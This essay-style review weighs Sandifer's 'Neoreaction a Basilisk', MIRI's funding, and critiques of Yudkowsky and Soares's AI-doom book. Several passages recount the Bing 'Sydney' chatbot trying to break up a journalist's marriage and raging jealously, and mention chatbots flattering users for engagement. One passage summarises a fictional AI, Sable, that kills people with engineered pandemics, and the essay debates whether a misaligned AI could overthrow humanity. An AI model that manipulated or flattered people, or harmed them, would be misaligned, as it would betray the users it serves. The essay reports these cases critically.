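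In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. The main reason, according to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*, was one outstanding machine learning researcher's praise for MIRI's work on "logical induction", a way of assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. Most of its advisers' arguments still left it sceptical of MIRI's research. Good Ventures, a foundation that works with Open Philanthropy, lists another $150,000 in June 2018 to help programmers retrain for AI safety. Open Philanthropy added $2,652,500 in February 2019, and in April 2020 MIRI (2020) announced the largest grant it had received so far, $7,703,750 over two years.

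These five grants total about $14.8 million. All of them postdate Sandifer's post, but anyone who cites the 2012 review today should mention them. They don't vindicate the research, however. MIRI (2025) says technical work was its main focus only until about 2022, and that it has since turned to warning about superintelligence.

### Malaria nets and the end of the world

Whether Yudkowsky's priorities are as absurd as the blurb suggests depends on how much difference a donation makes. In May 2026, GiveWell approved $276.0 million for 92 million insecticide-treated nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which it expects to avert 67,000 deaths (*Against Malaria Foundation — ITN Campaigns in DRC in 2027-2029*, 2026). That is about $4,100 per death averted, so $1 million would save roughly 240 people.

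At worst, advanced AI could kill all 8 billion people now alive. To save as many lives on average as the nets do, $1 million spent on AI risk would have to reduce the chance of that by:

240 ÷ 8,000,000,000 ≈ 1 in 33 million.

At $5,000 per death, the figure would be 1 in 40 million. By the same calculation, the five grants to MIRI would have had to reduce the risk by about 1 in 2.2 million. Also counting the people who would otherwise be born in the future makes the required reduction even smaller.

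The argument is attractive because one in 33 million sounds easy to achieve. But researchers can't measure MIRI's effect the way they measure that of nets, by comparing villages with and without them, because they have no world without MIRI to compare with ours. They can't even be sure that MIRI's effect is beneficial. In 2012 Karnofsky thought that the institute's theory of Friendliness would increase the risk of extinction, if it changed the risk at all. A donation that raised the risk by 1 in 33 million would do as much harm, on average, as the nets do good.

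Yudkowsky distrusts this kind of arithmetic too. The name for the problem, "Pascal's mugging", came from his institute. In the example, an unarmed mugger threatens a catastrophe unless you hand over your wallet. However little you believe him, he can always describe one large enough to make paying look like the better bet. Karnofsky found that many of the institute's supporters argued that even a tiny chance of success would justify a donation. He found that Yudkowsky and other leading figures there rejected this argument and thought people should donate only if the institute was strong and had a strong case.

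Yudkowsky's case rests on catastrophe being likely. According to Arc, he now puts the odds of doom at 99.5%, so his argument doesn't depend on a tiny probability of disaster. But a donor also needs to know how much another million dollars would help, and someone so pessimistic might expect it to help very little. The blurb's comparison with malaria is therefore a fair challenge to anyone who claims to know that AI safety is the better buy, though it doesn't show that nets are better. A funder also doesn't have to choose only one. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, helped pay for the nets in the Congo.

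### Yudkowsky's forecasts and real AI systems

Sandifer's claim that Yudkowsky's work has "nothing to do with anything that is actually happening" in AI research was fairest as a description of his methods. In his posts of the 2000s, he imagined AI systems as programs that people coded by hand. In 2016, Open Philanthropy's advisers strongly agreed that MIRI's theoretical research was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, produced powerful AI within twenty years. By 2022, deep learning was clearly the leading approach.

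However, her claim is out of date as a description of the problem he was worried about. He feared that a capable system might pursue something other than what its makers wanted. Microsoft's Bing chatbot became a small example of this in 2023, a year after her interview. Collier recounts that it took on a persona called "Sydney", tried to break up the marriage of the *New York Times* journalist Kevin Roose, and responded with jealous rage when it failed.

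Developers have since learned to prevent most such outbursts. In September 2025, Collier wrote that ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users and that open hostility like Sydney's was extremely rare. But she doesn't expect the same methods to work on far more capable systems.

The chatbot that acted jealous was a real product, and it went wrong in the way Yudkowsky had warned about, though on a tiny scale, so "purely science fiction" no longer describes his worry. This one case is still far from showing that AI will kill everyone.

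Some critics still call AI risk science fiction. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, set out their case for a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Watkins thinks its best chapters are the three that tell a story about an AI called Sable, which reduces the human population with engineered pandemics. He concludes that Yudkowsky's real subject has always been his fear of death. But Watkins admits that he can't say whether AI will one day kill us all, and even if he is right about why Yudkowsky believes it will, that doesn't settle whether the belief is true.

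Other reviewers criticize the steps of the argument. Lawfare lists three questions the book leaves open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI could actually overthrow humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman one. Sydney's rage is some evidence on the first question and almost none on the second. A critic in The Argument (*If someone builds it, will everyone die?*) agrees with about half of what Yudkowsky and Soares say, but finds that they prove "a fair bit less" than they state. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, object that a book with such a title should be full of evidence and isn't. They have a stake in the matter, since their critics say their company's work will destroy the world. Even Transformer's friendlier reviewer, who hopes the book will be a wake-up call, calls it a chore to read.

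Collier gives the most detailed criticism. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that engineers train modern AI systems instead of designing them piece by piece, and so can't write human values into them, which means we should expect the systems to end up with alien goals. But Yudkowsky had already reached this conclusion in 2006, when he assumed that people would design AI by hand, so Collier doubts that it depends on the facts about training. She adds that today's models learn from human writing, and that when they have misbehaved, their motives have not been especially alien. Yudkowsky and Soares cite Sydney as a case of an AI becoming alien, but Sydney's jealousy is a human motive. Chatbots' flattery is just as easy to explain, since it keeps people engaged and makes the models more profitable.

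Collier's main objection concerns the speed of AI progress. Yudkowsky and Soares say humanity gets only one try at aligning a superintelligence, which makes sense if AI leaps from below human ability to far above it so quickly that we can learn little from earlier systems. Collier finds only two sentences about such a leap in the introduction and no defence of it anywhere. Yudkowsky replied that his arguments don't depend on it. She disagrees because even fast progress, if continuous, would let researchers learn from the failures of weaker systems before they face one that could kill everyone.

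## How did rationalists and other readers respond?

Before the book came out, Sandifer was already responding to critics who accused her of trying to slander rationalists, and Yudkowsky in particular, by linking them to neoreaction. Yudkowsky raised this worry himself when news of the book first spread. By Sandifer's account, though, nydwracu, a blogger active in both rationalist and neoreactionary circles, pushed the accusation hardest, along with a theory that the book was communist propaganda.

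Sandifer replied to this complaint in a May 2016 post on Eruditorum Press. She said Yudkowsky was not a neoreactionary and called him "one of the good guys", apologised for anything she had written that suggested otherwise, and offered to change it if she could. She pointed out that the book also discusses Fanon and the socialist novelist China Miéville, and that nobody would conclude from this that Moldbug was a socialist. But she admitted that a title joining "neoreaction" to "basilisk" was insinuating something.

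nydwracu answered in the comments that the contents hardly mattered. The book would do as much for the "false Yudkowsky-NRx narrative" (NRx is short for neoreaction) if it held nothing but pictures of Teletubbies. Some of the reviews on Goodreads bear him out. A backer who reviewed the book in August 2016 called it a counterblast against "three alt-right thinkers", one of them Yudkowsky. Two months later another reader referred to all three as neoreactionaries. Others noticed the difference, including one who called Yudkowsky "a third figure who arguably doesn't belong". Sandifer's disclaimer was sincere as far as anyone can tell, but the grouping still misled some of the people who read her.

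In a 2022 interview with Robinson, Sandifer was less careful to distinguish Yudkowsky from the neoreactionaries. She said that Thiel had "bankrolled" both Yarvin and Yudkowsky, and described "a network of people here who are increasingly powerful" and very scary. When Robinson described the rationalists as a community that drifts into "sometimes fascist beliefs" and has influence in Silicon Valley, she agreed about the influence and did not dispute the rest. The published interview, which the magazine condensed, does not repeat her point that Yudkowsky rejects neoreaction. A reader who knew her views only from this interview could easily take him for Yarvin's ally.

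### The links between the two movements

Sandifer's evidence for a connection is mostly a list of people, starting with Yarvin. According to The Bulwark's *Curtis Yarvin's Cranky Yearnings*, he was a "prolific commenter" on Overcoming Bias before he started his own blog in 2007. Sandifer went further with Robinson and said that Yarvin got his initial readership there. In *Geeks for Monarchy*, the technology reporter Finley (2013) says instead that he started out on "sites like 2blowhards". Yarvin may well have commented on both. But anyone can comment on a blog, and he later wrote against Yudkowsky, with what Sandifer calls the ardour of an ex-believer.

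Michael Anissimov is a closer link, because Yudkowsky's institute paid him, as its media director according to Finley. After leaving, he wrote *A Critique of Democracy: A Guide for Neoreactionaries* and, with some friends, started a neoreactionary site called More Right, a pun on LessWrong. Yudkowsky was not pleased about the site. Anissimov's career shows that a person could go from one movement to the other, but it doesn't show that the first led him to the second.

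The Bulwark reports that Thiel put seed money into Tlon, the software company Yarvin founded in 2013. Finley adds that Tlon's other founder held a Thiel Fellowship and that Thiel also backed Yudkowsky's institute, though Finley denies suggesting a conspiracy. This funding makes Sandifer's word "bankrolled" fair enough, but her word "network" needs more support. An investor can fund a software start-up and an AI charity for quite different reasons, and she gives no evidence that Thiel saw them as parts of one project.

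Scott Alexander, whose writing owes a lot to Yudkowsky, published two long pieces on neoreaction in 2013, a sympathetic summary and a rebuttal. In her 2016 post, Sandifer described the summary as one of the better ones and the rebuttal as "ridiculously bogged down in tiny details of arguments". In 2022 she didn't mention the rebuttal. She called Alexander "a gateway to outright fascist ideas" and said that in his personal beliefs he was "a racist authoritarian", without quoting anything he had written.

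Sandifer doesn't offer enough evidence to test the claim about his private beliefs. The gateway claim is at least plausible, because a persuasive summary of a bad doctrine may win converts whom a long rebuttal doesn't win back. But other readers may have arrived curious and left unconvinced, and Sandifer has no figures for either group.

Alexander gave his account in *What Ever Happened To Neoreaction?*, an Astral Codex Ten retrospective written ten years after the rebuttal. He had looked into neoreaction, decided it was bad, and written 30,000 words against it. Neoreaction's supporters and enemies both assumed that anyone who engaged with it at such length must like it, and he says the enemies harassed him for years. He tentatively concludes that the rebuttal wasn't worth it.

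He also thinks that the movement was "stillborn", a few hundred very online people playing at being monarchists. Neoreactionaries wanted competent elites to rule, but in 2016 the American right turned to Trump, who ran against elites, and young people who wanted an edgier conservatism joined the alt-right instead. Better movements took over whatever had been attractive in neoreaction. For example, campaigners for more housing now make its complaint that modern countries can't build anything, without supporting monarchy. Putin's invasion of Ukraine also undermined the claim that dictators are at least competent.

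Sandifer's view in 2022 was nearly the opposite. She told Robinson that Yarvin had influenced Thiel, the Senate candidates J.D. Vance and Blake Masters, and probably Steve Bannon. Vance has since become vice president, which makes it hard to say that Yarvin's writing had no influence. The disagreement is partly about what counts as neoreaction. In Astral Codex Ten's *Moldbug Sold Out*, Alexander argues that Yarvin dropped his early ideas, which Alexander remembers as "genuinely interesting speculations" that may not have been realistic. The movement could therefore have died even as Yarvin gained more powerful readers. But his success with politicians isn't evidence about Yudkowsky, whose only part in that story is that he once wrote for the same blog as Yarvin and took money from the same investor.

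### How many neoreactionaries were on LessWrong?

Sandifer also relied on people active on LessWrong in its heyday, who told her that "a significant chunk" of the community was vocally neoreactionary and that a larger chunk was willing to take the ideas seriously. LessWrong polled its own users, so readers can check part of this account.

In *2012 Survey Results* (2012), which drew 1,195 responses, 30 people (2.5%) picked "reactionary" from a list of political labels, compared with 429 progressives (36.3%) and 278 libertarians (23.5%). On another question that allowed write-in labels, 19 (1.6%) called themselves "Moldbuggian". *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis Part Four* (2016) covered the forum and the blogs and groups that had grown up around it. It lists 28 neoreactionaries among 1,515 people sorted by politics (1.8%), or about 0.9% of everyone who took the survey, including those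 who skipped the question.

If "a significant chunk" means a large share of users, these figures contradict it. But only about 600 of the people who answered in 2012 had ever posted or commented, so if all 30 reactionaries were among them, they made up 5% of that group, enough for regular visitors to notice.

Sandifer's more careful claim, that neoreactionaries were more common on LessWrong than in the rest of the world, is almost certainly right. If Alexander is correct that there were only ever a few hundred of them, 19 followers of Moldbug is a remarkably high number for one survey of one forum. The 2012 survey also found more reactionaries than conservatives, of whom there were 24.

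None of this explains how they got there. Rationalism may have prepared people for neoreaction, as some of Sandifer's readers conclude. One wrote on Goodreads that she uses the book to explain why rationalist communities "have been such fertile ground for far right recruitment". But neoreactionaries may also have come because LessWrong users were willing to argue about nearly anything, or because both movements appealed to the same sort of person. In 2012, 89% of respondents were men, half were 26 or younger, and practical computing was the most common profession. We would need to know what people believed before they joined to tell these explanations apart, and neither set of figures shows that. They also don't show how many progressives and libertarians found neoreaction interesting, so the claim about a "larger chunk" remains hearsay.

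The 2012 results count against something else Sandifer told Robinson, that rationalists think themselves "at least infallible on a collective level". Respondents guessed when the statistician Thomas Bayes was born and said how sure they were of being within twenty years. Of those who were about 50% sure, 17% were right. *2012 Survey Results* called this "atrocious", found that experienced users had done no better, and wondered what everyone was doing on the site. Asked to describe the site in 140 characters, one user wrote "EY cult", after Yudkowsky's initials, and another wrote "Robot god apocalypse cult spinoff from Harry Potter". Rationalists may be arrogant in other ways, but people who publish this about themselves don't think they are infallible.

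### The first reviews

Sandifer described the responses of 2016 in her round-up on Eruditorum Press, and the judgements of quality below are hers.

Sandifer reports that Yudkowsky told everyone to stop talking about the book, which he would refer to only as "[CENSORED]". She was delighted, and remarked that he was at least consistent in his reaction to basilisks. The two cases differ, though. He had deleted Roko's post because he thought some version of the idea might hurt people who read it. He had already said he was worried about being tied to neoreaction, which would be an ordinary reason not to give the book publicity.

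Other rationalists ignored his advice. The review by nostalgebraist that led Sandifer to revise some passages was a long series of posts with a mixed verdict. She also counted the series in her favour, arguing that a worthless book would hardly have drawn such a long and nuanced response. Her argument is a little too convenient, because people also write at length about bad books, as she had just done with Moldbug.

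psybersecurity wrote a review in three parts that Sandifer called a "good bad review". He had made a serious effort to understand the book, she thought, and had sensible reasons for not liking it. He also tried turning her own method on her in a post called "Pwning Sandifer", which she judged middling but a good result for a first attempt. Her favourite part was his horror at Thomas Ligotti, whom he pronounced "nothing more than pure unadulterated evil".

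A third rationalist, socialjusticemunchkin, responded with a pastiche of the book in roughly ten parts, deliberately leaving out part 9 because Moldbug had never written part 9c of his own introduction to his ideas. These reviewers don't fit Sandifer's later picture of a cult. They read an attack on their community's founder after he had asked people not to discuss it, and at least one of them praised parts of it.

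mesh_cos, who came to the book several years later, had a different objection. As a student, this reviewer had avoided it after hearing that it was a deliberate misreading of rationalism, but on reading it decided that "it wasn't so bad", though it held nothing surprising. But mesh_cos thought it embarrassing that Sandifer wrote so appreciatively about Land, "the guy who invented 'hyper-racism'", and so dismissively about someone who seemed much less awful. The suggested reason is that Land sounds like an academic. His experimental fiction therefore gets a close reading, while Yudkowsky's educational Harry Potter story gets a sneer.

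mesh_cos admits to never having read Land, which makes it hard to judge whether he deserved the attention. Still, Sandifer's own explanation on Eruditorum Press supports the complaint. She said that Land intrigued her as "a fellow ex-humanities academic", and that computer science was outside her lane. She condemned Land's politics and liked Yudkowsky as a person, so she wasn't kinder to Land in every sense. But she gave Land the kind of reading she was trained to give, and that training was less use to her with decision theory, where several of her claims about Yudkowsky are wrong.

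### The dispute over David Gerard

Critics of the book have also attacked Gerard, its editor. In his 2024 profile of Gerard, tracingwoodgrains says Gerard has done "remarkable amounts of work" behind the scenes to shape how the public sees rationalists. Gerard had edited RationalWiki more than 30,000 times and Wikipedia more than 200,000 times, and had been a Wikipedia administrator since 2004. On Wikipedia he spent much of his time removing citations to outlets that editors had classed as unreliable, and arguing about which outlets were unreliable. According to the profile, he also gave interviews to journalists on subjects he cared about, then returned to Wikipedia to make sure someone added the right quotations to the articles.

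tracingwoodgrains accuses Gerard of judging sources by whether he agreed with them. On RationalWiki, for example, Gerard wrote of the *Huffington Post* that "The truth is not in them," but when Wikipedia's editors discussed the same outlet, he called it perfectly normal. tracingwoodgrains also found an old essay on Wikipedia's rules that Gerard had worked out largely with Sandifer, a fellow editor and close friend at the time. In it, Gerard warned that partisans could use the guideline on reliable sources "as a bludgeon", and tracingwoodgrains says he later did roughly that himself.

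Gerard declined to discuss any of this with tracingwoodgrains, saying that answering would not be a good use of his time and that the public records would surely supply enough for an article. tracingwoodgrains does credit him for almost always using his real name and for rarely trying to get his old posts deleted.

The *Huffington Post* example doesn't make any particular statement in Sandifer's book false, because an editor with inconsistent standards can still be right about LessWrong. The bigger problem is that her book and RationalWiki's article on the basilisk are not independent. Gerard worked on both, so a story that appears in both should be counted as having one source. But Sandifer told Robinson that Gerard saved the deleted discussion and put it on RationalWiki. If so, rationalists who want to show that critics misread Roko are also relying on his archive.

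### Other readers

Most readers outside this quarrel liked the book. Of the 460 people who rated it on Goodreads, 70% gave it four or five stars and 11% gave it one or two, for an average of about 3.9. One reader, owlectomy, found it "thoughtful, accessible, and well-written", which seemed unusual for a work of philosophy. Even a StoryGraph reviewer who gave it two and a half stars called it one of the funniest books they had read recently.

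That reviewer complained that the wit "soon became pure venom", some of it aimed at disabled people and drug addicts, and that Sandifer kept trying to beat neoreactionaries at their own game. Another reader thought she often seemed keener to ridicule her subjects than to explain why anyone would believe them. This is a serious fault for someone who wants to know what is wrong with Yudkowsky's arguments, because mockery is just as effective when the reader has misunderstood the position being mocked.

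The other common complaint is that the book is poorly organized. One Goodreads reader admired Sandifer's essay on Scott Alexander's prose style and wanted more like it, but gave up because the title essay was "just too disorganized". A second got lost in thirty pages on Blake, looked again, and still couldn't say what the point was, though he thought the book was the best book-length treatment of the alt-right he had found. Pavol Hardos, who liked the book, wrote that the link between Moldbug, Land and Yudkowsky "never quite coheres, but it does rhyme", which is about as strong a link as the evidence of overlap supports.

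The star ratings are weak evidence of whether Sandifer is right. Many of the early reviewers had backed the Kickstarter or followed her writing on *Doctor Who*, and a single score covers seven essays, of which Yudkowsky figures mainly in one. Readers disagree about whether that essay is the best or the weakest. The novelist Kit Power gave the collection five stars on StoryGraph while explaining that he knew none of the source material and couldn't vouch for anything she said about it. Sandifer had told people they didn't need to know the sources, so his unfamiliarity with them was probably common, though he was unusually frank about it.

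Journalists have consulted Sandifer more about Yarvin than about Yudkowsky. Robinson, who edits the magazine *Current Affairs*, interviewed her after *Vanity Fair* reported on Yarvin's ties to Republican candidates. He praised her for reading thousands of pages of Yarvin's writing as Moldbug so that other people don't have to. He never mentioned Yudkowsky by name, and Sandifer first named him when Robinson asked her to explain the basilisk in the title.

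Readers also cited the book in discussions elsewhere. In the MetaFilter thread *In its house at R'lyeh, dead AI waits Deep Dreaming* (2018), a commenter described the article under discussion as "basically a precis of Neoreaction A Basilisk". Another had liked its explanation of the basilisk but couldn't see what that had to do with neoreaction, the alt-right or capitalism. Academics have since connected the basilisk to neoreaction too. Zoda (2021), a thesis held at Baylor University, has a section on the basilisk as "Neoreactionary Hyperstition", a term from Land's circle for a fiction that helps make itself real. This is a claim about what neoreactionaries did with Roko's idea, and it can be true even though Yudkowsky rejected both the idea and their politics.
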